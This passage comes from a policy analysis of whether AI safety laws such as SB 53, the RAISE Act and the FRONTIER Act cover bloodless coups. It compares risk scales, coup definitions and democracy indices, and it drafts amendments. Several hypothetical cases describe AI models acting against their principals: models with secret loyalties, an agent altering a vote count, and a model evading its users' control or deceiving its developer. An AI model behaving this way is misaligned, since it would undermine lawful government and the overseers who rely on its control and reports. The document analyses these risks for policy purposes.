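Other scorers could easily score the decree differently. Someone who thought the threats to institutions and individuals were slight, because the decree lasted less than six hours, might give each of them a 1. The total would then be 8, a C. Someone who thought control of the media was enough for a 3 would reach 11, an E. A difference of one point can change the grade, so the scale isn't precise. But even the lowest of these totals gives the same grade as 51 deaths, so the decree would cross a threshold set at C under any of these scores.

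A developer assessing a model before release would have to score what the plotters might achieve. If the soldiers had held the chamber, arrested the party leaders and kept the newspapers closed, all four characteristics would probably score a 3, which would give an E.

The Dutch method counts only structural impairment, so an analyst might decide that six hours of martial law did not impair any institution in the required sense and give it no grade. Norway's scale makes no explicit allowance for duration, so a decree that fails overnight can score nearly as high as a dictatorship that lasts for decades. The Dutch method is better for measuring damage afterwards, but Norway's is better for assessing what an AI model might help someone attempt, because nobody knows beforehand whether parliament will vote in time.

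Under either method, some stolen elections would not rate as grave. If an AI agent reversed the result of one election for governor, the event would score 0 on Norway's first characteristic, which covers only national bodies. It would score 1 for the damage to institutions, 3 for the attack on democratic values and 0 for personal security, for a total of 4, or an A. An American version would need to treat state governments as important in their own right.

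Norway's overall score can also understate a takeover, because it adds the results for ten kinds of harm. The grades A to E are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points, and a total between 11 and 20 counts as small. A takeover that got an E for democratic values and no points for anything else would score 16, so its overall consequences would count as small. Public fear and economic disruption would probably add more points in practice, but a threshold based on the total could still exclude a quiet coup while including a flood that did moderate damage of many kinds. Damage to lawful government needs its own threshold, as casualties and property have in SB 53.

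### American aid law and the word "coup"

Congress has restricted foreign aid after coups since the 1980s, so U.S. practice offers a good view of how officials apply the word "coup". The provision, usually numbered section 7008 of the annual appropriations act, covers several kinds of direct aid to a government. It applies if the military deposes a "duly elected head of government", or plays "a decisive role" in a coup or decree that does so. Aid can resume when the secretary of state certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), the provision doesn't define "duly elected" and sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has happened.

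The missing deadline mattered a great deal in Egypt's case. In July 2013 the army removed President Mohamed Morsi, elected the year before, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. The facts were public within hours and seemed to fit the provision exactly. But Egypt was a close ally that received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, and the State Department never issued a determination either way, maintaining that the law did not require one. Congress later passed separate language that let aid to Egypt continue despite the restriction, subject to conditions.

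The State Department eventually applied the law to Niger. Soldiers detained President Mohamed Bazoum on July 26, 2023, and the Congressional Research Service's 2023 edition of the same brief dates the restriction to October, about 11 weeks later. In the meantime, American officials avoided the word "coup". Crisis Group attributes this mostly to the aid restriction and only partly to Niger's importance in counterterrorism. It also points out that using the word would not have triggered the law, which depends on an assessment of the facts.

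The State Department drew finer distinctions in earlier cases. In 2009 it called the removal of Honduras's president a coup but denied that it was a military coup, partly because the legislature and courts had endorsed the army's actions. After Niger's previous coup, in 2010, it noted that the president had unlawfully extended his own rule, which suggested that he was no longer duly elected. It still suspended aid in both cases, but in a way that let officials restart some programmes.

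These delays happen mainly because the officials who decide whether a coup has occurred could lose programmes they value by saying so. The wording of Section 7008 is less to blame, since it is precise enough for most outsiders to apply on the day of a coup. A developer that sells models to an army would have the same conflict of interest if it had to report that the army had used them in a coup. In the 2023 fiscal year, Congress tried to reduce the problem by letting the secretary of state waive the restriction for particular programmes, which may make it easier for officials to admit that a coup has happened. The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, to help Gabon with maritime security after a coup there.

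The provision is much too narrow to copy into a law about AI. It would not cover a self-coup like the one Yoon attempted, because a president who closes the legislature does not depose anyone. It also would not cover a company executive who took over a government through secretly loyal software, unless the armed forces played a decisive part. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of extending the restriction to civilian leaders who bypass term limits, but Congress had not done so when its brief appeared in September 2025.

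### How researchers code coups and democratic decline

Political scientists have no aid budget to protect, and they use rules whose results others can check. For example, Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt by a few facts about who acted, how, and whom they tried to remove.

Even with such rules, researchers often disagree about what happened. For 1950–2017, Marshall and Marshall count 55 more coup attempts than Powell and Thyne but 25 fewer successes. Part of the gap in successes arises because Marshall and Marshall require the new executive to rule for a month, while Powell and Thyne require seven days. The totals probably understate the disagreement, because two lists of similar length can contain different events.

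A small difference in the rules can change whether a coup counts as successful. In Burkina Faso in September 2015, the presidential guard detained the interim president and put its own general in charge, but he had to give up power about a week later. The coup failed under the one-month rule, but under the seven-day rule the answer depends on the hour from which the days are counted. A statute that covered attempts as well as successful coups would avoid this problem, and a developer would not need to predict how long a new ruler would last.

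Indices of democracy cover self-coups, for which coup datasets are little help. The best known come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that aims to have at least five experts answer each of its more subjective questions about a country. One question is whether members of the executive respect the constitution, with answers from 0 (they violate it whenever they want without legal consequences) to 4 (they never violate it). Another is how often the government obeys the highest court's decisions when it disagrees with them, from 0 (never) to 4 (always).

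Experts apply these scales differently, so one may give a 2 where another would give a 3. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is, and publishes a range of uncertainty with each result. It then combines many answers into indices between 0 and 1. To identify periods of democratic decline, researchers using its data commonly require a total fall of at least 0.1 in the index of electoral democracy, a cutoff that could serve as a ready-made threshold.

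The experts might also share a bias that comparing their scores wouldn't reveal. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little evidence of a worldwide decline, and that experts may simply have become more pessimistic. Scholars connected with V-Dem replied that simple indicators miss many of the ways leaders weaken democracy, and that they found little sign of growing pessimism in the expert scores. Because specialists with decades of data disagree about the trend, a developer would have good grounds to contest a penalty that depended on a fall of 0.1.

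V-Dem's indices are also too slow for incident reports, because they appear once a year. Its March 2025 report reclassified South Korea from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy about three months after the decree. International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2025) describes a faster system, in which researchers report on events in each country every month and rate their effects on a scale from "exceptionally negative" to "exceptionally positive". Even a monthly report could miss both states' deadlines for reporting incidents.

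### Legislation that names civil liberties

At least one AI bill in the U.S. Congress covers non-physical harm. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025. It would require developers of advanced models to submit information about them to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment (Reason, 2025). The department would also collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines to include loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

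That clause would cover some harms that SB 53 does not. A model that helped a president jail his critics without trial would erode civil liberties even if nobody died, and the clause requires no dollar loss. But it has no scale for judging what is "significant", so a developer would have to guess. Read literally, the "and" also suggests that an incident must damage civil liberties, competition and labour markets all at once, which would exclude a coup that did not affect labour markets. The drafters probably meant any one of the three. It is also unclear whether civil liberties include the right to have the winner of an election take office, which may be almost the only right that an altered vote count takes away.

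A vague definition does less damage in a programme that collects data than in a law that punishes companies, because the department could refine its categories as it learned. But this bill would also make deployment depend on approval, so companies have a strong reason to want clear terms. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the present session ends in January 2027.

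The European Union's AI Act already uses broader language. Its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious property damage. Tying the harm to existing legal duties makes it more precise than "erosion", but the definition sets no minimum scale for such breaches, so it could cover both the unlawful rejection of one job applicant and the abolition of elections.

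### The measures against the four tests

| Measure | Can a developer use it before release? | Can an outsider check it? | Does it avoid judging ordinary politics? | Does it work within days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch scale | Yes, by scoring a scenario | Partly | Partly | Possibly, for a first estimate |
| Norwegian scale | Yes, by scoring a scenario | Partly | Partly | Possibly, for a first estimate |
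| Swiss indicators | Yes, but they miss constitutional harm | Poorly | Poorly | Possibly, for a first estimate |
| Section 7008 | Yes, for military coups | Yes, on most of the facts | Mostly | Yes in principle, but often not in practice |
| Powell and Thyne's definition | Yes, for most coups | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for an attempt |
| V-Dem's indices | With difficulty | Yes, since the data are public | Partly | No |
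| Hawley-Blumenthal clause | Poorly, since it has no scale | Poorly | Poorly | Unclear |

The European scales do best on the first test because they are designed for events that haven't happened. A developer could write a scenario in which its model helps a leader close the legislature, and have constitutional lawyers and former officers score it. A death count has no real advantage here, because predicting 51 deaths also relies on a scenario and expert judgement.

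Likelihood is harder to measure. DSB declines to estimate it for intentional acts, mainly because it can change too quickly. Switzerland instead rates how plausible an attack is, on a scale from 1 to 5, by averaging the likely perpetrators' intent and ability with the feasibility of the plan. A developer is well placed to judge whether its model makes a plan more feasible. It knows less about intent, which Switzerland rates partly using information from its intelligence service. But developers have no better access to terrorists' intentions than to generals', and under SB 53 they are already expected to judge the risk that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon.

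Publishing scores matters more for outside checking than making them precise. Norway's directorate documents the basis for its assessments and lets the participants in its seminars, often 20 to 40 people, comment on a draft. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection keeps individual estimates confidential, so outsiders can see the agreed result but not how much the experts disagreed. If a developer published each score with a reason, as in the table for South Korea, an attorney general could at least challenge a particular score.

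The hardest part of measuring this harm is distinguishing it from ordinary politics. The Dutch guide rates impairment of the courts as considerable if a substantial part of parliament publicly questions how judges are doing their job, which American politicians of both parties do routinely. Norway's scale depends partly on whether people "perceive" an attack on their values, and supporters of a president who defies a court may perceive the court as the attacker. Definitions of a coup mostly avoid this problem because they depend on specific acts, but they exclude self-coups, whose legality is usually the most disputed.

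Some parts of the Dutch list would be easier to defend in an American court. The list includes deliberate physical obstruction of members among the ways a parliament can stop working. Television viewers in Seoul could see soldiers attempting this four months before the Constitutional Court ruled on the martial law decree. An outsider can also usually establish within days whether a legislature could meet or whether the certified winner of an election took office. Tests based on these facts would miss a slow takeover in which the legislature keeps meeting and obeys, and there may be no way to cover that without making political judgments.

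Who scores the harm also matters. About two thirds of the 265 experts who contributed to the Swiss analysis work in the public sector, and in Norway a state directorate makes the final decision. That is sensible for floods, but in a self-coup the officials who grade the damage may answer to the person causing it. California's emergency office answers to the governor rather than the president, so it could judge a self-coup by the president with some independence, but perhaps not one by the governor.

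## Amendments that would cover a bloodless seizure, and who could adopt them

A legislature could add the loss of lawful government as a third kind of harm, alongside casualties and dollar losses, and judge it by facts that outsiders can check within days, such as whether a parliament could meet. That change alone would still not cover most coups planned with an AI model, because the incident would also have to involve conduct listed in the law.

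To see why, let D and P again stand for casualties and property loss, and A, B and C for the listed conduct. Let S stand for a seizure of power, and N for new listed conduct that consists of helping with one. The possible tests are then:

- new harm only: (D > 50 or P > $1 billion or S) and (A or B or C);
- new conduct only: (D > 50 or P > $1 billion) and (A or B or C or N);
- both: (D > 50 or P > $1 billion or S) and (A or B or C or N).

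Suppose generals follow a model's plan to close a parliament, and nobody is hurt. S and N are true and everything else is false. If an amendment adds only the new harm, the incident fails the second bracket because people directed the model throughout. If it adds only the new conduct, the incident fails the first because there were no casualties or property losses. A statute that covered incidents meeting either of these tests would still not cover the coup, because S and N have to appear in the same test.

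### Sample wording

All but one of the amendments below depend on a definition of a seizure of power, which could read:

> "Seizure of power" means using force, threats, bribery, falsified votes or official records, or unauthorised control of a computer system to take or keep control of all or a substantial part of the executive, legislature or courts of a country or state, without authority under the constitution and laws in force when the attempt began. The term includes an attempt that uses armed force, stops the legislature or highest court from meeting, or alters the declared result of an election. Acts under one plan are a single incident.

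| Amendment | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| New harm | After "property", insert "or a seizure of power" |
| New conduct | Add a fourth entry to the list: "Providing expert-level assistance in planning a seizure of power, or doing a substantial part of the work of carrying one out" |
| Both | Make both insertions |
| Open clause | Add a separate sentence: "Catastrophic risk also includes a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to another harm to public safety, security or lawful government of comparable severity" |

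The reference to laws in force "when the attempt began" prevents a leader who captures the courts from making his takeover lawful afterwards. The definition also covers failed attempts. Its last sentence lets a self-coup that unfolds over several months count as one incident, which is doubtful under the enacted wording. The definition includes threats and bribery because the present list has neither coercion nor bribery. It excludes city and county governments so that a disputed school board election doesn't count as a catastrophe.

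The new conduct is modeled on the weapons clause, which covers human misuse because it is about assistance. But that clause copied word for word would not cover the loyal AI workforce that Davidson and colleagues describe. Guarding the door of a parliament takes no expertise, so a robot guard would not be giving expert-level assistance. The second half of the entry covers such work.

The open clause is modelled on the one in SB 1047. It has to be a separate sentence because, if it were added to the casualty and property thresholds, it would still apply only to harm involving the listed conduct and so would not cover the generals' coup.

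### The six cases under each amendment

| Case | New harm | New conduct | Both | Open clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the US Capitol | Outside | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| South Korea's martial law decree | Outside | Outside | Meets the definition | Probably meets it |
| Secretly loyal model in government offices | Meets the definition | Outside | Meets the definition | Probably meets it |
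| Altered vote count | Meets the definition | Outside | Meets the definition | Disputed |
| Coup planned with a model | Outside | Meets the definition | Meets the definition | Probably meets it |
| Power grid disabled during a coup | Meets the definition | Meets the definition | Meets the definition | Meets the definition |

Adding the new harm would cover the two bloodless cases in which the model acted without supervision or evaded its users' control. It would not cover the colonels' coup, which killed 80 people but involved no listed conduct. Adding the new conduct would cover the coup but not those two cases. The power grid case already meets the present definition, so no amendment changes whether it is covered.

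With both changes, only the Capitol attack remains in dispute. The crowd stopped Congress from meeting for several hours, and the state could argue that this was an attempt to keep the losing president in office. But a model that wrote speeches and helped recruit marchers may not have given expert-level help in planning a seizure of power, particularly if the organisers asked only for help with a rally. The state would have a much stronger case if the model had planned how to break into the building and stop the count.

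These results describe the events as they happened, but a developer's duties concern future risks. If only the new conduct were added, a developer whose model could plan a martial law decree would have to consider whether soldiers might fire on a crowd, so a decree like South Korea's could qualify in advance. The developer could then meet its duty by making shootings less likely while leaving the model just as useful to the president. With both changes, it would have to reduce the risk of the takeover itself.

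The open clause has no measure of severity, so its results are less certain. A developer could argue that a stolen election for governor isn't comparable to 51 deaths, because it scores poorly on Norway's scale, which covers only national bodies. The clause could also cover far more than coups. If the 300 victims of the saboteurs who used a closely supervised model to destroy a dam counted as "another harm" of comparable severity, the clause would cover that case too, and the list of conduct would hardly matter. A court would probably avoid that result by reading "another" to mean a harm other than casualties or property loss. The colonels' coup would then qualify because it damaged lawful government, regardless of the 80 deaths.

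### Lawful politics

An amendment must not make developers treat ordinary politics as a catastrophe. Adding only the new harm or only the new conduct carries little risk of this, because half of the present test would remain. If only the harm were added, a model would still have to escape control or commit a crime without human supervision, for example. If only the conduct were added, there would still have to be a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. If both were added, only the definition of a seizure of power would separate coups from lawful politics.

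A campaign that uses a model to write advertisements and choose which voters to target falls outside the definition, even if the advertisements are dishonest, because it gains power by winning votes. To keep such campaigns out, the sample wording uses "falsified votes or official records" instead of "fraud", a word losing candidates often apply to their opponents' campaigns. A model that sent voters a notice in the election office's name with the wrong date for the vote would be harder to classify. The notice imitates an official document, but every vote cast is genuine and the count is accurate. A legislature that wanted to cover this should mention it expressly.

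Impeachment removes a president under the constitution, so a model could draft the charges and prepare witnesses without helping anyone seize power. That would hold even if a court later found a procedural mistake, as long as nobody had used threats, bribes or another prohibited method. But the model would be helping with a seizure of power if soldiers surrounded the chamber until its members voted to convict. The 2009 removal of Honduras's president falls between these cases, because soldiers flew him out of the country but the legislature and courts endorsed what they had done.

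A lawsuit asking a judge to throw out 100,000 ballots is also outside the definition, even if the judge rejects every argument in it. Documents prepared alongside a lawsuit can be harder to classify. In 1960, Hawaii's acting governor certified that Richard Nixon had won the state, but Democratic electors signed certificates for John F. Kennedy while a recount was under way. The recount showed that Kennedy had won. In December 2020, Donald Trump's supporters signed certificates for him in seven states that Joe Biden had won. The sample wording doesn't cover the signing in either case, because signing a certificate involves no armed force, doesn't stop a legislature from meeting and doesn't alter the declared result. If an official used a false certificate to declare the wrong winner, the definition would cover that act.

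Peaceful protest uses none of the prohibited methods, and neither does leaving the state to deny opponents a quorum, as Texas Democratic legislators did in 2021 and 2025. A sit-in that illegally stops a state legislature from meeting for an afternoon is a closer case. The best argument for leaving it out is that protesters who want to block a bill don't intend to govern in the legislature's place. The word "control" supports that argument, but a cautious legislature could add a sentence excluding protests by people who don't intend to govern.

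The wording covers armed revolt against a dictator because it protects any government with legal authority, however it came to power. Congress limited its restriction on aid after coups to cases where the military removes an elected leader. A state could add a similar limit, but developers would then have to judge which governments count as elected. It might be better to accept that developers must assess the risk of their models helping to overthrow a dictator, since neither law forbids them to release a model that poses it.

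The open clause protects lawful politics much less, because it doesn't mention methods or legal authority. An attorney general could claim that a large number of lawsuits or a very effective propaganda campaign threatened the "security" of the state. Expressly excluding campaigning, litigation, impeachment and peaceful assembly would remove most of that danger.

Companies could still object that the combined amendment is too vague and that it forces them to publish views about politics. The vagueness objection is weaker here than it would be against a criminal statute, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that economic regulation can be less precise, partly because businesses can study it before they act. Both acts also already use the terms "expert-level" and "materially." But the Court requires more precision when a law threatens speech, so the strength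 of the vagueness objection depends largely on the second objection. The best reply to that one is that a developer would be reporting facts about its product, such as whether the model will alter vote totals or lock legislators out when someone tells it to. The developer would not have to name any politician as a danger or stop its model from discussing politics. This reply is less convincing for planning, because a plan consists of words, but a legislature could reduce the problem by requiring companies to publish only what they tested and what they found.

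### Other provisions that would need to change

California would have to amend the definition in two places, because the whistleblower chapter in the Labor Code has its own copy, as the text in AGORA shows. If California changed only the main definition, an employee could still report that the company had broken the act, for instance by ignoring its own framework. But the protection for reporting a danger would still use the old definition, leaving safety staff with weaker protection than the new duties called for.

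A matching change to the Labor Code would not be quite enough, because the code's protection applies only when a catastrophic risk endangers "public health or safety". A company could argue that a plan to falsify an election threatens neither, so the legislature would also need to add lawful government to that phrase. The same phrase appears in the rule on anonymous internal reports.

The incident reporting rules would mostly need no separate amendment. They already cover harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so a seizure of power would become reportable in both states. They also cover a model that deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates an increased catastrophic risk. A model with a secret loyalty running in a government's payment system would meet that test much more easily once control of the government was itself a listed harm. The 24-hour emergency rule would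 still apply only to dangers of death or serious physical injury, so a developer that discovered a bloodless coup in progress could wait for the ordinary deadlines, which would be too late to help stop most coups.

The legislature would also need to add a date to the exclusion for lawful federal activity. Under the sample definition, legality depends on the law in force when the attempt began, but the exclusion sets no date. Unless the two dates matched, a president who obtained a favourable ruling halfway through a self-coup could rely on the exclusion.

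### What California's agencies and legislature can do

No California agency can add seizures of power to SB 53. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the models and companies the act covers. It does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", so it has no duty to consider whether the law covers the right harms. The department must also assess recent evidence relevant to the act's purposes and could mention AI-assisted coups there, but only as a comment in a report to the legislature.

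The Office of Emergency Services has even less influence over the definition. Under the act, it can make regulations only to designate federal rules that companies may follow instead of the state's incident reporting rules. From January 2027 it must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. These summaries are unlikely to give legislators evidence that the act should cover coups, because developers don't have to report bloodless seizures of power under the present definition.

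An amendment needs either a majority in both houses and the governor's signature, or voters' approval through a ballot initiative. A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that states can update such laws fairly easily, because many legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year. The procedure is that easy, but the politics would be harder, because companies value having California's definition match those of New York and Illinois, and the amendment would make it differ.

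SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the three definitions, to favour simplicity and aim for wording that companies can apply before they train or deploy a model and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are also useful for whoever drafts the amendment. The sample wording is fairly easy to verify, since reporters and courts can usually establish whether a legislature met or who took office. It does worse on simplicity, because a developer would need legal advice about what a "substantial part" of a government is.

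Cities can't add their own rules on managing catastrophic risk, because SB 53 overrides local laws on that subject adopted since the start of 2025. San Francisco could argue that a rule about bloodless coups is still allowed, because the state's definition of catastrophic risk leaves them out. A company would reply that the legislature meant to regulate frontier developers uniformly across the state, and a court might well agree.

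### How far New York's office can go

New York gave its new office inside the Department of Financial Services wider powers. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate bill, authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office could define terms that the act doesn't. For example, it could specify that all the acts in one planned takeover are a single incident, or that a model secretly serving the chief executive is evading its developer's control. Either rule would bring more coups within the definition without changing its text. A rule adding a third kind of harm would go beyond implementing the act, and a court would almost certainly strike it down.

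The same section lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". Its examples include information gathered after critical safety incidents and the transmission of frameworks to the office. The wording doesn't limit these requirements to catastrophic risk, so the office could try requiring large developers to report how they test for secret loyalties, or whether their models will help someone close a legislature. A company that refused could face penalties, because the attorney general can sue over a missing document "required to be published or transmitted under this article".

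A developer would have two good arguments against such a rule. First, the requirement must be consistent with the act's underlying purpose, and the legislature's findings mention catastrophic risks but not elections or coups. Second, New York's highest court has stopped agencies from making policy choices that belong to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) it struck down a state health council's smoking rules, and in 2014 it struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for similar reasons. Part of the test is whether the agency needed its special expertise to write the rule, and a financial regulator has no obvious expertise in seizures of power.

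The office's best chance would be a narrow reporting rule about secret loyalties. Such loyalties can lead to casualties or theft as well as to a quiet takeover, so the rule would serve the act's existing purpose. Even if a court upheld it, the rule would only require developers to disclose what they do about the danger, not to do more.

From January 1, 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with "recommended updates to this article, if any". Unlike California's review, the report covers the whole act, so the office could recommend a new definition of catastrophic risk. The office can't put its recommendation into effect, and legislators can act sooner.

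Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the amended RAISE Act, also introduced New York Senate bill S10456. It would require the office to adopt regulations by July 1, 2028 that set minimum standards for large developers' risk management frameworks. At present, a company can comply with a weak framework that it wrote itself. The office would have to consult the attorney general, academics, civil society and developers, and review its regulations every year for gaps.

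S10456's standards would aim to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", but the bill doesn't amend the definition of catastrophic risk. The office could therefore require better tests for biological weapons but not for bloodless coups, because it may fill gaps only in its own regulations. If the legislature also adopted the combined amendment, S10456 would let the office require a minimum level of protection against seizures of power. Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) records that the bill went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee on May 15, 2026, and lists no later action as of that month. If the bill doesn't pass by the end of 2026, it will lapse with the legislative session, and Gounardes would have to reintroduce it.

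### Federal preemption

A state amendment could also fail if federal law preempts, or overrides, it. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and the Constitution would have the same effect on New York's act. No federal statute preempts either act so far. Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a December 1 conference.

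The Trump administration has tried other methods. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes both and reports the view of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. The order can't repeal an amendment to SB 53, but it could lead to a lawsuit against one.

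Political pressure may matter sooner than a lawsuit. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans from frontier model developers. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state bill that treated a president's self-coup as a catastrophic risk would probably meet at least as much opposition.

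Congress has so far been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk was largely the same as the states'.

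### A federal copy of California's definition

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the closest thing to a federal version of SB 53. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. The bill copies California's harm threshold, single-incident rule and exclusions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it pending in committee in September.

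Two of the bill's changes would help against some takeovers. The bill would add cyber weapons to the weapons clause, so helping to develop a tool to shut down a country's telephone network could count even if officers closely supervised the model. It would also require developers to report unauthorised changes to a model's weights, and any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. A company that found a secret loyalty planted by a rogue engineer would have to report it, but if the chief executive had ordered the change, the company could argue that it was authorised. A bloodless self-coup in which the model only obeyed orders would remain outside the definition.

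The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. An amendment requiring developers to publish how they manage the risk of a coup would appear to be such an obligation.

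But the bar on transparency rules uses the bill's own definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out bloodless seizures of power. A state could therefore argue that it could still require disclosures about them, especially in a separate law that used a different term for the danger. Developers would have to respond that coups are catastrophic risks because they often lead to mass casualties, which is the opposite of what they would argue under SB 53 today. The state's argument would be weaker for incident reporting, because that part of the bill covers AI safety and security incidents more generally.

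On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a different approach, under which federal law would be a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. The new text had not appeared by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, but Democrats will control both houses of the next one, so Trahan will have a better chance of passing her version.

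A minimum of this kind would suit the combined amendment, because a definition that covers more harms is more protective in that respect. But the FRONTIER Act requires annual audits and SB 53 doesn't, so California's amended law could protect more against coups while doing less to check compliance. A court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

The National Governors Association suggests another division of work, in which Washington would oversee risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Those risks would include a coup against the federal government, but then officials appointed by the president would be responsible for protecting against a self-coup by that president.

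Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges before a final order. If the Act's definition of catastrophic risk included seizures of power, a president who wanted to stay in office unlawfully could have the secretary accuse an opponent's AI supplier of helping with a coup and suspend its model in the last weeks of a campaign. Adding seizures of power to the definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be less dangerous, because neither law contains a power to suspend a model. A federal amendment should keep seizures of power out of section 8, or require a judge's approval before an order on those grounds.

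None of these bills or drafts would add the seizure of power to the definition, and no such proposal seems to be before Congress or the legislatures of California and New York. That is hard to confirm, because state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 alone, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The closest federal wording is the civil liberties clause in the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal.

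If Congress copied California's definition of harm unchanged, the omission of bloodless coups would become harder to correct. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that decide which companies the law covers, but could not change which harms it covers. ARI asks for similar flexibility over which developers and incidents a federal law covers, but doesn't mention the definition of harm. Adding bloodless coups would then take another act of Congress, and unless Trahan's minimum had become law, the states might no longer be free to add them first.
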